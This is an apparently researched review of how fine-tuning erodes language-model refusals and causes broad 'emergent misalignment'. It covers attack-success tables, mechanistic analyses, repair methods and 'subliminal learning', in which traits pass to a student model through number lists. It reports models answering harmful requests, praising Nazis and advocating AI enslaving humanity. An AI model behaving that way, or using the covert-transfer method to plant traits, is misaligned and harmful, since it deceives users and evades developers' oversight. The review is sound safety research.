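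Someone could test the t⁴ law without calculating curvature by saving a model at steps 10, 20, 40 and 80 of harmless fine-tuning at a constant learning rate, and measuring each time how much less probable its original refusals had become. Under the law, this drop would grow about sixteenfold each time the number of steps doubled, as long as training was still in its early phase. Growth of about fourfold would suggest that the weights had been moving into sensitive directions from the start.

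## How harmless training data weakens refusals

The curvature theory was an attempt to explain an effect researchers had been seeing since 2023. That year, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on data that any customer might use (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023). The datasets were Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains instructions about images. Each model went through its dataset once. The team then gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The table gives the share of answers with the worst rating.

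| Training data | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | Llama-2 before | Llama-2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | – | – | 0% | 18.8% |

Refusals weakened unevenly. With every dataset, both models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals further. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes, forgetting and a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless, but tested neither.

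### What happens in newer models

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, got a much larger effect from much less data. They gave some copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra refusal training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, which lowered the attack success rate against those copies to 0% on the benchmark from 2023. Then they fine-tuned all the weights on 100 examples from Alpaca.

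| Starting model | Attack success rate before | After 100 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Llama, 256 extra refusals | 0% | 85.7% |
| Llama, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| Qwen, 256 extra refusals | 0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 67.5% |

Three of the four copies with extra refusal training were less safe than the released model after the same fine-tuning. A perfect score on a safety test is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning.

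The training was fairly harsh, though, with five passes through the examples at 2.5 times the learning rate used for Llama-2 in the main 2023 experiments. The released Llama's score on MMLU, a broad four-choice exam, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, although Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild. Guessing scores 25%, so the model lost almost a third of its margin over guessing. The same general damage may explain part of the collapse in refusals.

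Gentler training can also weaken refusals, depending on the data. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 adapted models from eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, mostly with LoRA and 1,600 examples each. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B answered 0.7% of harmful requests before this training. It answered between 34% and 59% after training on general or coding instructions, but at most 1.4% after training on maths problems or medical exam questions. The other models mostly followed the same pattern, except for OLMo-2-13B, whose share rose by 23 to 35 points after training on maths problems.

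For *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, the paper behind the SafeTune software, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of harmless data. Of the 16 resulting models, 15 refused less on average across seven tests. Maths data reduced refusals by at most 5.6 points, while Dolly reduced them by between 26 and 44. Code reduced them by 0.3 points in Qwen3-4B and 64.5 points in Llama-3.2-3B, so testing only the Qwen model would have made code look safe.

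The clinical model mentioned earlier, trained on 8,000 consultations, comes from the same paper. Its refusal rate fell from 87.0% to 57.5% on the HarmBench test and from 96.0% to 81.5% on AdvBench, while its score on MedMCQA, a medical exam, fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%. This was a single run, so the exact size of the drop in refusals is uncertain. Together with Cao and colleagues' results with medical exam questions, the drop suggests that the form of the data matters more than the subject. In a consultation, someone asks for help and gets it, as also happens when a model complies with a harmful request.

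### The same data in other languages

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless English exchanges into eight other languages, including Hindi, Portuguese and Irish. They fine-tuned six small models on each version and tested them with 440 harmful requests in both English and the training language.

Gemma-3-1B originally answered 30.2% of the harmful requests in English, but it answered 65.5% after training in English and 76.8% after training in Hindi. The larger Gemma-3-4B hardly changed when it was trained and tested in English, but after training in Portuguese it answered four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Changes in general ability did not reliably predict these results.

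The rate for Qwen3-0.6B instead fell from 83.2% to 69.8% after training on English data and to 36.5% after Hindi. The model also became less willing to answer harmless requests, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that it was breaking down rather than becoming safer.

A model's refusals can weaken even in a language that its fine-tuning data did not contain. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. A safety classifier flagged 17.9% of its Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2% before fine-tuning, and they detected no change in English. Leaving out the Korean instructions made no detectable difference. Three Korean readers from outside the team confirmed that the answers had become more harmful, but they estimated the rise at 40% to 75% of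 the classifier's figure.

The same team also changed the weights at random, by as much as fine-tuning had. Two of these changes moved the Korean rate by +0.3 and −0.3 points, compared with +14.1 for fine-tuning. The size of the change alone cannot explain the loss, as expected from the earlier argument about random movements.

### Four explanations and what they predict

Besides the curvature theory, researchers have proposed four main explanations. They overlap, and more than one could be true of the same model.

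| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Safety training mainly shapes the first few words of an answer | Holding those words steady during fine-tuning preserves refusals |
| A few training examples push the weights against safety | Refusals survive if someone removes those examples |
| The task data resemble the data used for safety training | Less similar data do less damage |
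| Fine-tuning disrupts the route from recognising harm to refusing | The adapted model still recognises the harmful requests that it answers |

### The first few words of an answer

A chat model writes one token at a time. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is therefore a product:

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(rest of h | x, h₁)

where h₁ is the first token. Safety training can make the product tiny by reducing only the first factor. Say it cuts that factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.8. The harmful answer's probability drops from 0.4 to 0.0008, and the model looks very safe. If later fine-tuning brings the first factor back up to 0.25, the probability returns to 0.2, because nothing further along in the answer was holding it down.

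*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) provides evidence that safety training in real models mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its predictions for harmful answers differed from the base model's mostly in the first few tokens. Making the base model, which had no safety training, begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%.

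They then tested the prediction in the table by fine-tuning with a brake on the opening tokens. At each position t, the method multiplies the usual training gradient by

w = 2σ(βΔ), where Δ = ln π_start(y) − ln π_new(y)

Here y is the training token at that position, π_start and π_new are the probabilities that the starting model and the current model give it, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At first Δ is zero and w is 1, so training proceeds normally. Once the model has tripled a token's probability, w falls to 0.2 if β is 2, but only to 0.95 if β is 0.1. The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so that the first five tokens would soon stop changing while the model kept learning the others.

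Ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised Llama-2's attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. With a safeguard added to the fine-tuning, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the model's summaries were nearly as good as those after ordinary fine-tuning. The safeguard worked equally well on a dataset of database queries. On maths problems, ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate only to 3.3%, so the safeguard had little to prevent, and it lowered accuracy by 4.3 points.

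So the opening words matter a great deal in Llama-2. The experiment does not explain why harmless data shift them in some models and not others. Gemma-1.1-7B had the same ordinary fine-tuning on summaries, but its rate rose only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

If safety is too shallow, developers could try to make it deeper. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, and the resulting model lost less safety when fine-tuned on harmless data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged form of safety training that suppresses unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100 as a standard method does. That result does not establish whether the extra depth would survive a customer's fine-tuning.

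### Conflicting examples

Gradient conflict is the idea that a minority of harmless-looking examples cause most of the weakening of refusals. To find them, one can compute the cosine similarity between an example's gradient g and the gradient h from a set of openly harmful examples, g·h / (‖g‖‖h‖). A high value means that training on the harmless example also moves the weights towards answering harmful requests. Guo and colleagues credit this view to He, Xia and Henderson (2024) and to Guan and colleagues (2025), who each devised a way to rank examples.

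They put it to the test by fine-tuning Llama-3.1 on the 100 Alpaca examples that each ranking considers least dangerous.

| Starting model | 100 random examples | Safest 100, He's ranking | Safest 100, Guan's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra refusals | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 extra refusals | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

The supposedly safest examples still pushed the attack success rate above 50% every time, and in one case they raised it more than random examples did. If a hospital filtered its consultations this way, its model might lose fewer refusals, but it would still lose many.

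This is good evidence against blaming a few bad examples, but weaker evidence against gradient conflict in general. Even the examples ranked lowest for conflict may still conflict. The rankings are also computed before training starts, and under the curvature theory an update that is harmless at first can become damaging later.

### Similarity to the safety data

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's internal representations of the developer's original safety-training data with its representations of the fine-tuning task. When the two were highly similar, the fine-tuned model was much easier to prompt into giving harmful answers. Low similarity reduced its harmfulness score by up to 10.33%.

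This could explain why general instructions do more damage than maths problems. The requests in Alpaca look like those in a typical safety dataset, except that the right response is to help. It doesn't explain why OLMo lost refusals after training on maths. Similarity of meaning can't explain the language results either, because Hawkins and colleagues' exchanges meant nearly the same thing in every language but had very different effects. The model's internal representations might still differ between languages, which would make the explanation consistent with these results, but someone would have to measure them.

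For the hospital the idea has a practical problem. It can't compare its consultations with a safety dataset that the developer has never published.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that answers a harmful request may have lost the ability to tell that the request is harmful, or it may still be able to tell and answer anyway. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, so Cao and colleagues examined the model's internals.

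For each starting model, they trained probes, simple linear classifiers that score how harmful a request is from the model's internal activity. They then froze the probes and applied them to the adapted models to check whether the original trace of harmfulness was still there. A newly trained probe could have found a different trace. They took readings at the last token of the request and at the last token before the answer, which differ because chat software inserts a few formatting tokens between the request and the answer.

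To measure how well a probe separates the two kinds of request, they used

d′ = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless ones) / pooled standard deviation

and divided the value in the adapted model by the value in the starting model. A result of 1 means that nothing was lost. At the end of the request, the result lay between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 adapted models, including one that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, it had a median of 0.38 in models whose refusals had weakened and 0.87 in the others. Across all the models, the more refusals had weakened, the lower it was, with a rank correlation of −0.87. Within a single model, the harmful requests that it went on to answer had drifted furthest towards the harmless side.

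Forgetting what harm looks like is therefore an unlikely cause, though the evidence has some gaps. On requests from sources not used to train the probes, the result at the end of the request was lower, with a median of 0.84 in models whose refusals had weakened. Fine-tuning also disturbs the last token before the answer in ways unrelated to harm. A probe for the length of the request lost some of its separation there too, though much less than the harmfulness probe did in the models with weakened refusals. And a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

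### The layer read-out and activation patching

Guo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and also attribute the fault to the network's last layers. Two of their experiments examine the model just before it begins its answer.

The layer read-out, often called a logit lens, takes the activity after each layer ℓ and converts it into word scores as though it were the final layer. The quantity of interest is

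m_ℓ = highest score of any refusal word − highest score of any compliance word

In the model with 10,000 extra refusals, m_ℓ becomes positive near the end of the network. After training on 100 harmless examples, the refusal score still rises from layer to layer, but the compliance score rises earlier and higher, so m_ℓ never becomes positive. The model still has a tendency to refuse, but a stronger tendency to comply overrides it. The read-out alone can't show that the model recognises harm, because it covers only harmful prompts, and the refusal score might rise just as much on harmless ones. The evidence that the model recognises harm comes from Cao and colleagues' probes.

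Activation patching is an intervention. The researchers run the same prompt through both models, copy the activity at one layer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, and let the fine-tuned model finish. They report

effect = (m_patched − m_unpatched) / (m_safe − m_unpatched)

If m is −4 in the fine-tuned model and +6 in the safe one, a patch that raises it to +1 has an effect of 50%. Patching the final layer had an effect of 96.9%, and patching from the fine-tuned model into the safe one made the safe model favour compliance. Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change.

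That conclusion doesn't follow, because the activity after the final layer goes straight to the step that produces word scores. Copying it across has to reproduce nearly all of the difference between the models, even if that difference arose in the first layer. The patches at earlier layers are more informative. They restored less, so the later layers of the fine-tuned model, or the activity it had stored for earlier words, were still making it more likely to comply.

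Cao and colleagues found that models with weakened refusals began to differ from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the network. In five of the eight model types, the difference was visible by the halfway point. The route from recognising harm to refusing does seem to break, but probably over many layers.

As further evidence that the damaged model kept its knowledge about safety, Guo and colleagues report that making it begin with "I'm sorry" cut its attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9%, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the copy with 10,000 extra refusals. They reason that an apology contains no knowledge about safety, so the knowledge must have survived in the model. But in 2024 experiments, Qi and colleagues had the same success with a base model that had never had safety training. Language models tend to continue an apology with a refusal because people do, so the method works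 whether or not anything from safety training is left.

### Does safety training sharpen or flatten the model?

The Fisher measurements are central to Guo and colleagues' theory and seem to contradict Springer and colleagues' curvature theory. In the curvature theory, refusals lie in a few sharp directions, but Guo and colleagues find that safety training makes the model flatter.

For each weight matrix they estimate the Fisher matrix from 100 harmful requests, each with a fixed refusal, and call its largest eigenvalue the sharpness. For comparison, they do the same with science questions and their correct answers. Three results matter here:

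- In the baseline model, safety was concentrated in fewer directions. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the total of the top 64, against 27% for science.
- Refusal training reduced the sharpness for safety by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers.
- Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it 11.2-fold in one matrix of the last layer, while it continued to fall in the middle layers. For science, the rise in the last layer was 1.2-fold.

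Part of the contradiction is only verbal, because the two teams make different comparisons. Springer and colleagues' theory requires a few directions to be much sharper than the others in the same model, while Guo and colleagues compare the sharpness of one model with that of another. If the eigenvalues fall from 100, 1 and 1 to 1, 0.01 and 0.01, the model becomes a hundred times flatter, but the first direction still accounts for 98% of the total. Both teams could be right about such a model, though the smaller eigenvalues would slow the damage that the curvature theory predicts.

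They also measure different things. The Fisher matrix in Springer and colleagues' theory averages over the responses that the model itself would give. Guo and colleagues use that version in their theory, but in their experiments they replace it with a proxy based on fixed refusals. This can change the value substantially, even for a model with only two possible responses. If the model refuses with probability p = σ(s), where s is a score that depends on the weights, the true Fisher value with respect to s is p(1 − p), whereas the proxy is (1 − p)².

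| Stage (invented figures) | p | True Fisher, p(1 − p) | Proxy, (1 − p)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before refusal training | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After refusal training | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| After harmless fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The true value falls 25-fold and then rises 9-fold, while the proxy falls 2,500-fold and then rises 100-fold. The proxy changes more because it depends on how badly the model predicts the refusal it is shown. Guo and colleagues took their 100 requests from the same dataset they had used for refusal training, so a steep fall was to be expected. The 11.2-fold rise may likewise partly reflect the loss of refusals, in which case that part of the rise can't be the cause of the loss.

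In this simple picture, a change in the model's confidence would scale the sharpness of every layer by the same factor. But the last layer became sharper while the middle layers became flatter, so the result isn't entirely an artefact of confidence. The measurements give some information about where the network changed, but they can't establish that sharpness made the refusals fragile.

Flatness is also a poor guide to safety under real fine-tuning. At p = 0.99, the score s is about 4.6. Lowering s by 1 only reduces p to 0.97, so the model seems very stable, but lowering it by 5 reduces p to 0.40. The Fisher matrix describes the effect of small changes, and fine-tuning may cause much larger ones. This would explain how models that looked flat could go from 0% to more than 59% with 100 examples.

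Researchers could settle most of the dispute by computing both versions of the Fisher matrix on the same prompts before safety training, after it, and again after harmless fine-tuning. If the true Fisher values also rose mainly in the last layer, the case for Guo and colleagues' account would be much stronger.

### Repairing refusals with safety examples

A model that still recognises harm may need very little training to start refusing again. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. But the safety examples restored only the refusals. The Llama model with 256 extra refusals originally scored 66.5% on MMLU, then 30.6% after fine-tuning on the 5,000 examples and 32.7% after the repair. Guo and colleagues didn't check whether the repaired models had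 begun to refuse harmless requests.

Nikkumbh and colleagues tested a method that works during fine-tuning. They collected 47 of Tiny Aya's own refusals and mixed five copies of each into the harmless training data. In two runs, the share of flagged Korean answers ended at 6.2%, close to the original 5.2%, but the share of harmless English requests the model refused rose from 9.6% to about 15%. Another method, SafeGrad, removes the part of each training update that conflicts with refusing. It caused no detectable increase in refusals of harmless requests, but left the flagged rate 4.4 percentage points above its original level. Both methods had some advantage because the refusals came from the same benchmark as the test, though from different prompts.

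Adding more safety examples doesn't always help. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on Alpaca, after which its rate of harmful answers was 31.8%. With 250 safety examples mixed into the data, the rate was 21.8%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%.

### Limits of LoRA and flatter optimisation

Other methods, such as LoRA and adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), try to prevent the damage by constraining the training itself. ASAM looks for regions where the loss is flat. At each step, it finds a nearby setting of the weights where the loss is especially high and uses the gradient there to update the actual weights. Guo and colleagues compared both methods with full fine-tuning on the released models. The table gives attack success rates.

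| Method | Llama, 100 examples | Llama, 5,000 | Qwen, 100 examples | Qwen, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75.4% | 71.2% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 32.7% | 60.3% |

LoRA protected refusals very well with 100 training examples. With 5,000, that protection was largely gone in Llama, but much less so in Qwen. LoRA also kept Llama's MMLU score at 65.3%, whereas full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples reduced it to 28.0%, barely above guessing. Cao and colleagues' results with 1,600 examples fit in between, with Llama answering at least a third of harmful requests after LoRA training on general instructions. A hospital training on thousands of consultations would have far too many examples to rely on LoRA alone.

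ASAM helped less, and by 5,000 examples it made little difference in either released model. This may be because ASAM is designed to find weights where the loss on the new task is flat, but doesn't require refusals to be insensitive to changes in those weights.

### Patching the finished model

A hospital that discovers the problem only after training can still try to fix it by editing the weights. Seth and colleagues did this by adding a fraction α of a safety vector (the task vector of a model with additional safety training) to their clinical model's weights, using the same arithmetic as merging.

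With α at 0.2, the refusal rate on HarmBench rose from 57.5% to 72.0%, and the exam score fell from 50.6% to 50.0%. A variant called SafeMerge, which decides layer by layer how much to change, reached the same refusal rate with an exam score of 53.1% and took about four seconds. Both methods restored about half of the refusals the model had lost.

The strength of the patch is critical. In a separate run, applying the safety vector at full strength reduced refusals to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%, which is worse than guessing. No theory yet predicts the right value of α, so the hospital would have to try several and repeat its safety and medical tests for each.

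## How training on one narrow task changes conduct elsewhere

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, and it can also change how the model answers harmless questions on subjects far from the fine-tuning data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure computer code, and the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. They named the effect emergent misalignment and published the work in *Nature* in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

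### The insecure-code experiment

The training data paired 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not warn of them (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers then asked it open questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would do with a single wish. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model, according to Nature Asia's notice on the article (2026). One recommended that AI enslave humanity. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, also showed the effect.

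The 20% rate of misaligned answers comes from eight questions that the team selected. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. In both cases, a second language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence.

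Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control model. The first learned from secure code written for the same requests and did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. The second learned from the same insecure code as in the main experiment, but the users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. It also behaved well on the standard questions, so the flaws alone can't be the cause. The two insecure datasets differ in what the code implies about its author, who is helping a teacher in the control and secretly harming a user in the main experiment.

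Later work has made the result of the second control less clear. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they wrapped the same questions in wording like that of the training requests ("I'm preparing materials for my class"), the rate rose to 7.1%, though in GPT-4o it was only 0.3%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. Nadaf, using a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, found that the innocent reason did not reduce misalignment. With it, 4.5% to 8.0% of answers were misaligned, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% without it.

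### Which data and models show it

Fine-tuning on wrong answers outside coding has the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers to questions in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to get money, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Incorrect answers in every field produced more misalignment than insecure code did, and correct answers to the same questions produced none. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. In mixed datasets, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong, compared with 75% for code.

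The same team also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning. They rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for incorrect answers that it produced itself, so it had no bad examples to copy. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced some misalignment with harmless data, by training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Training it to express popular tastes had no such effect.

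Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made the broadest comparison, with 8 open models and 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out test questions on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour they computed

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 60% gives Δ = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, half of the possible increase. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, had the second-highest average, 0.306.

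Neither extreme is easy to interpret. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the LoRA additions left a large part of it untouched. Qwen3.8 and the second-lowest model, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.079, were also the most recently released. Newer models might be harder to corrupt, but the other six show no such trend, and the team trained each combination only once.

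A more sceptical paper, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), produced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but most of this effect depended on the length of the responses. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned again.

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, which takes both images and text, on photographs of faces paired with racially stereotyped answers, then asked it about unrelated pictures and texts. A judge model scored the severity of misalignment from 0 to 100, and they kept the worst of three answers to each question. With LoRA at rank 128, the average score was 70.7 for questions with images and 41.2 for text alone. At rank 8, the averages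 were 39.1 and 1.2, so a text-only test at that rank would have missed nearly all the misalignment. However, the two tests used different questions, and those with images were more like the training data. The paper also reports that 10% harmful data was enough to cause substantial misalignment, but the score it gives, 39.12 ± 1.51, is identical to the one for rank 8, so one of the two may be a copying error.

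### A character already in the model

According to the leading explanation, models learn during pretraining to represent different kinds of writers. Text on the web comes from careful experts, trolls, fictional villains and many others, and representing what kind of person is writing helps a model predict the text. Fine-tuning on bad advice can then reduce the loss by strengthening a malicious or reckless character that the model already represents. Since that character also has opinions about money, politics and power, the model's answers on those subjects change too.

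A calculation with invented numbers shows how this would explain the control in which the user gives an innocent reason for wanting flawed code. Suppose the odds that the assistant is malicious rather than careful start at 1 to 99, and a malicious assistant is ten times as likely to slip a flaw into code. Each flawed example multiplies the odds by ten, so after three examples they are 1,000 to 99, a probability of 91%. If the user asks for the flaw, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the odds stay at 1 to 99. Fine-tuning doesn't literally do this calculation, but it may have a similar result.

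Wang and colleagues looked for such characters in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that re-expresses a model's activity as separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models and tested each by steering. Steering adds a multiple α of the feature's direction v to the activity h at one layer:

h → h + αv

The feature with the strongest effect, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text and to prompts that ask a chatbot to play a character without rules. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The increase in its activity also distinguished all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones. This increase was already visible when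 only 5% of the training data was bad, while answers to the standard questions still showed no misalignment. Several other strong features concerned sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended this to four open models. Steering with single features raised misalignment to as much as 62% in well-behaved models and brought misaligned ones close to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice may also share some of the components behind their misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the attention heads in such models, and three of the top five were the same in every model.

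Features found after fine-tuning could be a product of it, so Nadaf extracted the character from the Qwen model before any such training. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, first after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and then after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the answers were identical, the difference in the model's activity reflected the described speaker. A few directions in that activity captured much of the difference, and they overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects.

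If the columns of U are these directions, at right angles and of length one, then

h → h − UUᵀh

removes them from the activity. With this operation switched on throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing random directions instead left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the character's directions to the original model raised its rate from 0% to 45.4%, and adding a random direction did nothing.

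The model also failed to learn the task, with its measured adherence to the narrow bad behaviour falling from 0.90 to zero, which makes this evidence less decisive than it seems. A model that has not learned to give bad advice has nothing to generalise from, so the experiment can't show that these directions cause only the spread of bad behaviour to other subjects. Removing them after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The character probably contributes a good deal, but either it also affects the output in other ways or removing the directions at that stage is too weak.

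### Other explanations

The loss of safety training does not fully explain why fine-tuning on bad data makes a model broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It had some specific faults beforehand but was not broadly misaligned, and after training on wrong answers it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. Losing safety training may also contribute, since models without it became more misaligned than models with it in the reinforcement learning experiments.

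Another account treats broad misalignment as a by-product of fine-tuning, without assuming that the model adopts a character. Fine-tuning changes many weights to suit the task, and some of these also affect other answers. In the kernel described earlier, training on one input likewise shifts the answer to another when their gradients overlap. Springer and colleagues' higher overlap scores for bad advice after full fine-tuning would also fit this account. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activity on a test question before narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Where activity on the training and test questions was more similar, fine-tuning also shifted it in more similar ways.

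Nadaf tried to separate the two accounts by examining the first step of training. In 69% of 75 groups of questions, a step on insecure code pushed the model further towards misaligned answers than a step on the same code with an innocent reason, as the character account predicts. But the difference was only about 7% of the push the two steps had in common, and a step on harmless chat pushed harder than the one on insecure code, so most of that first movement had nothing to do with malice.

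A second test kept the amount of bad data fixed but spread it over four subjects instead of one. If the data serve as evidence about a character, more varied data should be stronger evidence. Misaligned answers made up 26.9% of the total with four subjects and an average of 15.4% with one, but the difference was not statistically reliable, and training on one pair of subjects produced 41.0%. A more sensitive measure, based on the probability the model assigns to misaligned answers, supported the character account. The result reversed when Nadaf also subtracted the change in the probability of good answers.

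It is also unclear why training produces a broad change when a narrow one would do. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule to look for models that learned the task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. The broad solution may be easier to reach. This is compatible with a pre-existing character, because strengthening something the model already has could take less training than building a new rule that applies only to code.

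Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have supported each account with different models, data and tests, so the accounts cannot yet be compared directly. The steering results are strong evidence that character-like features can cause misaligned answers, but they do not show how much of the change during fine-tuning occurs through those features.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

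In emergent misalignment, somebody can at least read the training data and find the bad advice. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, leaves nothing of that kind to find. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, repeated the experiment with Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, as follows:

1. Give a copy of the model, the teacher, a preference for some animal, for instance through an instruction that it loves owls.
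2. Ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, and keep only answers that consist of whole numbers below 1,000 in a consistent format.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 30,000 of these lists.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student names the teacher's animal far more often than before, and in Llama the rate approached 100% for some animals. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that misaligned behaviour can also pass to a student this way.

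Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point helps. Let teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and let J contain the derivatives of the model's outputs on the unrelated inputs, measured at θ₀. Learning the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small step Δ, which changes its outputs on those inputs by about JΔ. The student then takes a step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. That step is ηJᵀJΔ, and its dot product with the teacher's step is

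Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

So the student never moves against the teacher's direction, whatever the inputs are about. Because the step Δ reduced the loss on the trait, a small student step in a similar direction also reduces it, unless JΔ is zero.

Suppose a model has two weights, and learning to love owls moves them by (0.3, 0.1). An output on number lists has derivatives (1, 2), so it rises by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, a student that starts from the same weights and copies this output moves by 0.1 × 0.5 × (1, 2) = (0.05, 0.1). Both weights move the same way as the teacher's, though the student trained only on number lists. A student with different starting weights would have different derivatives, and its outputs would differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides owls, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

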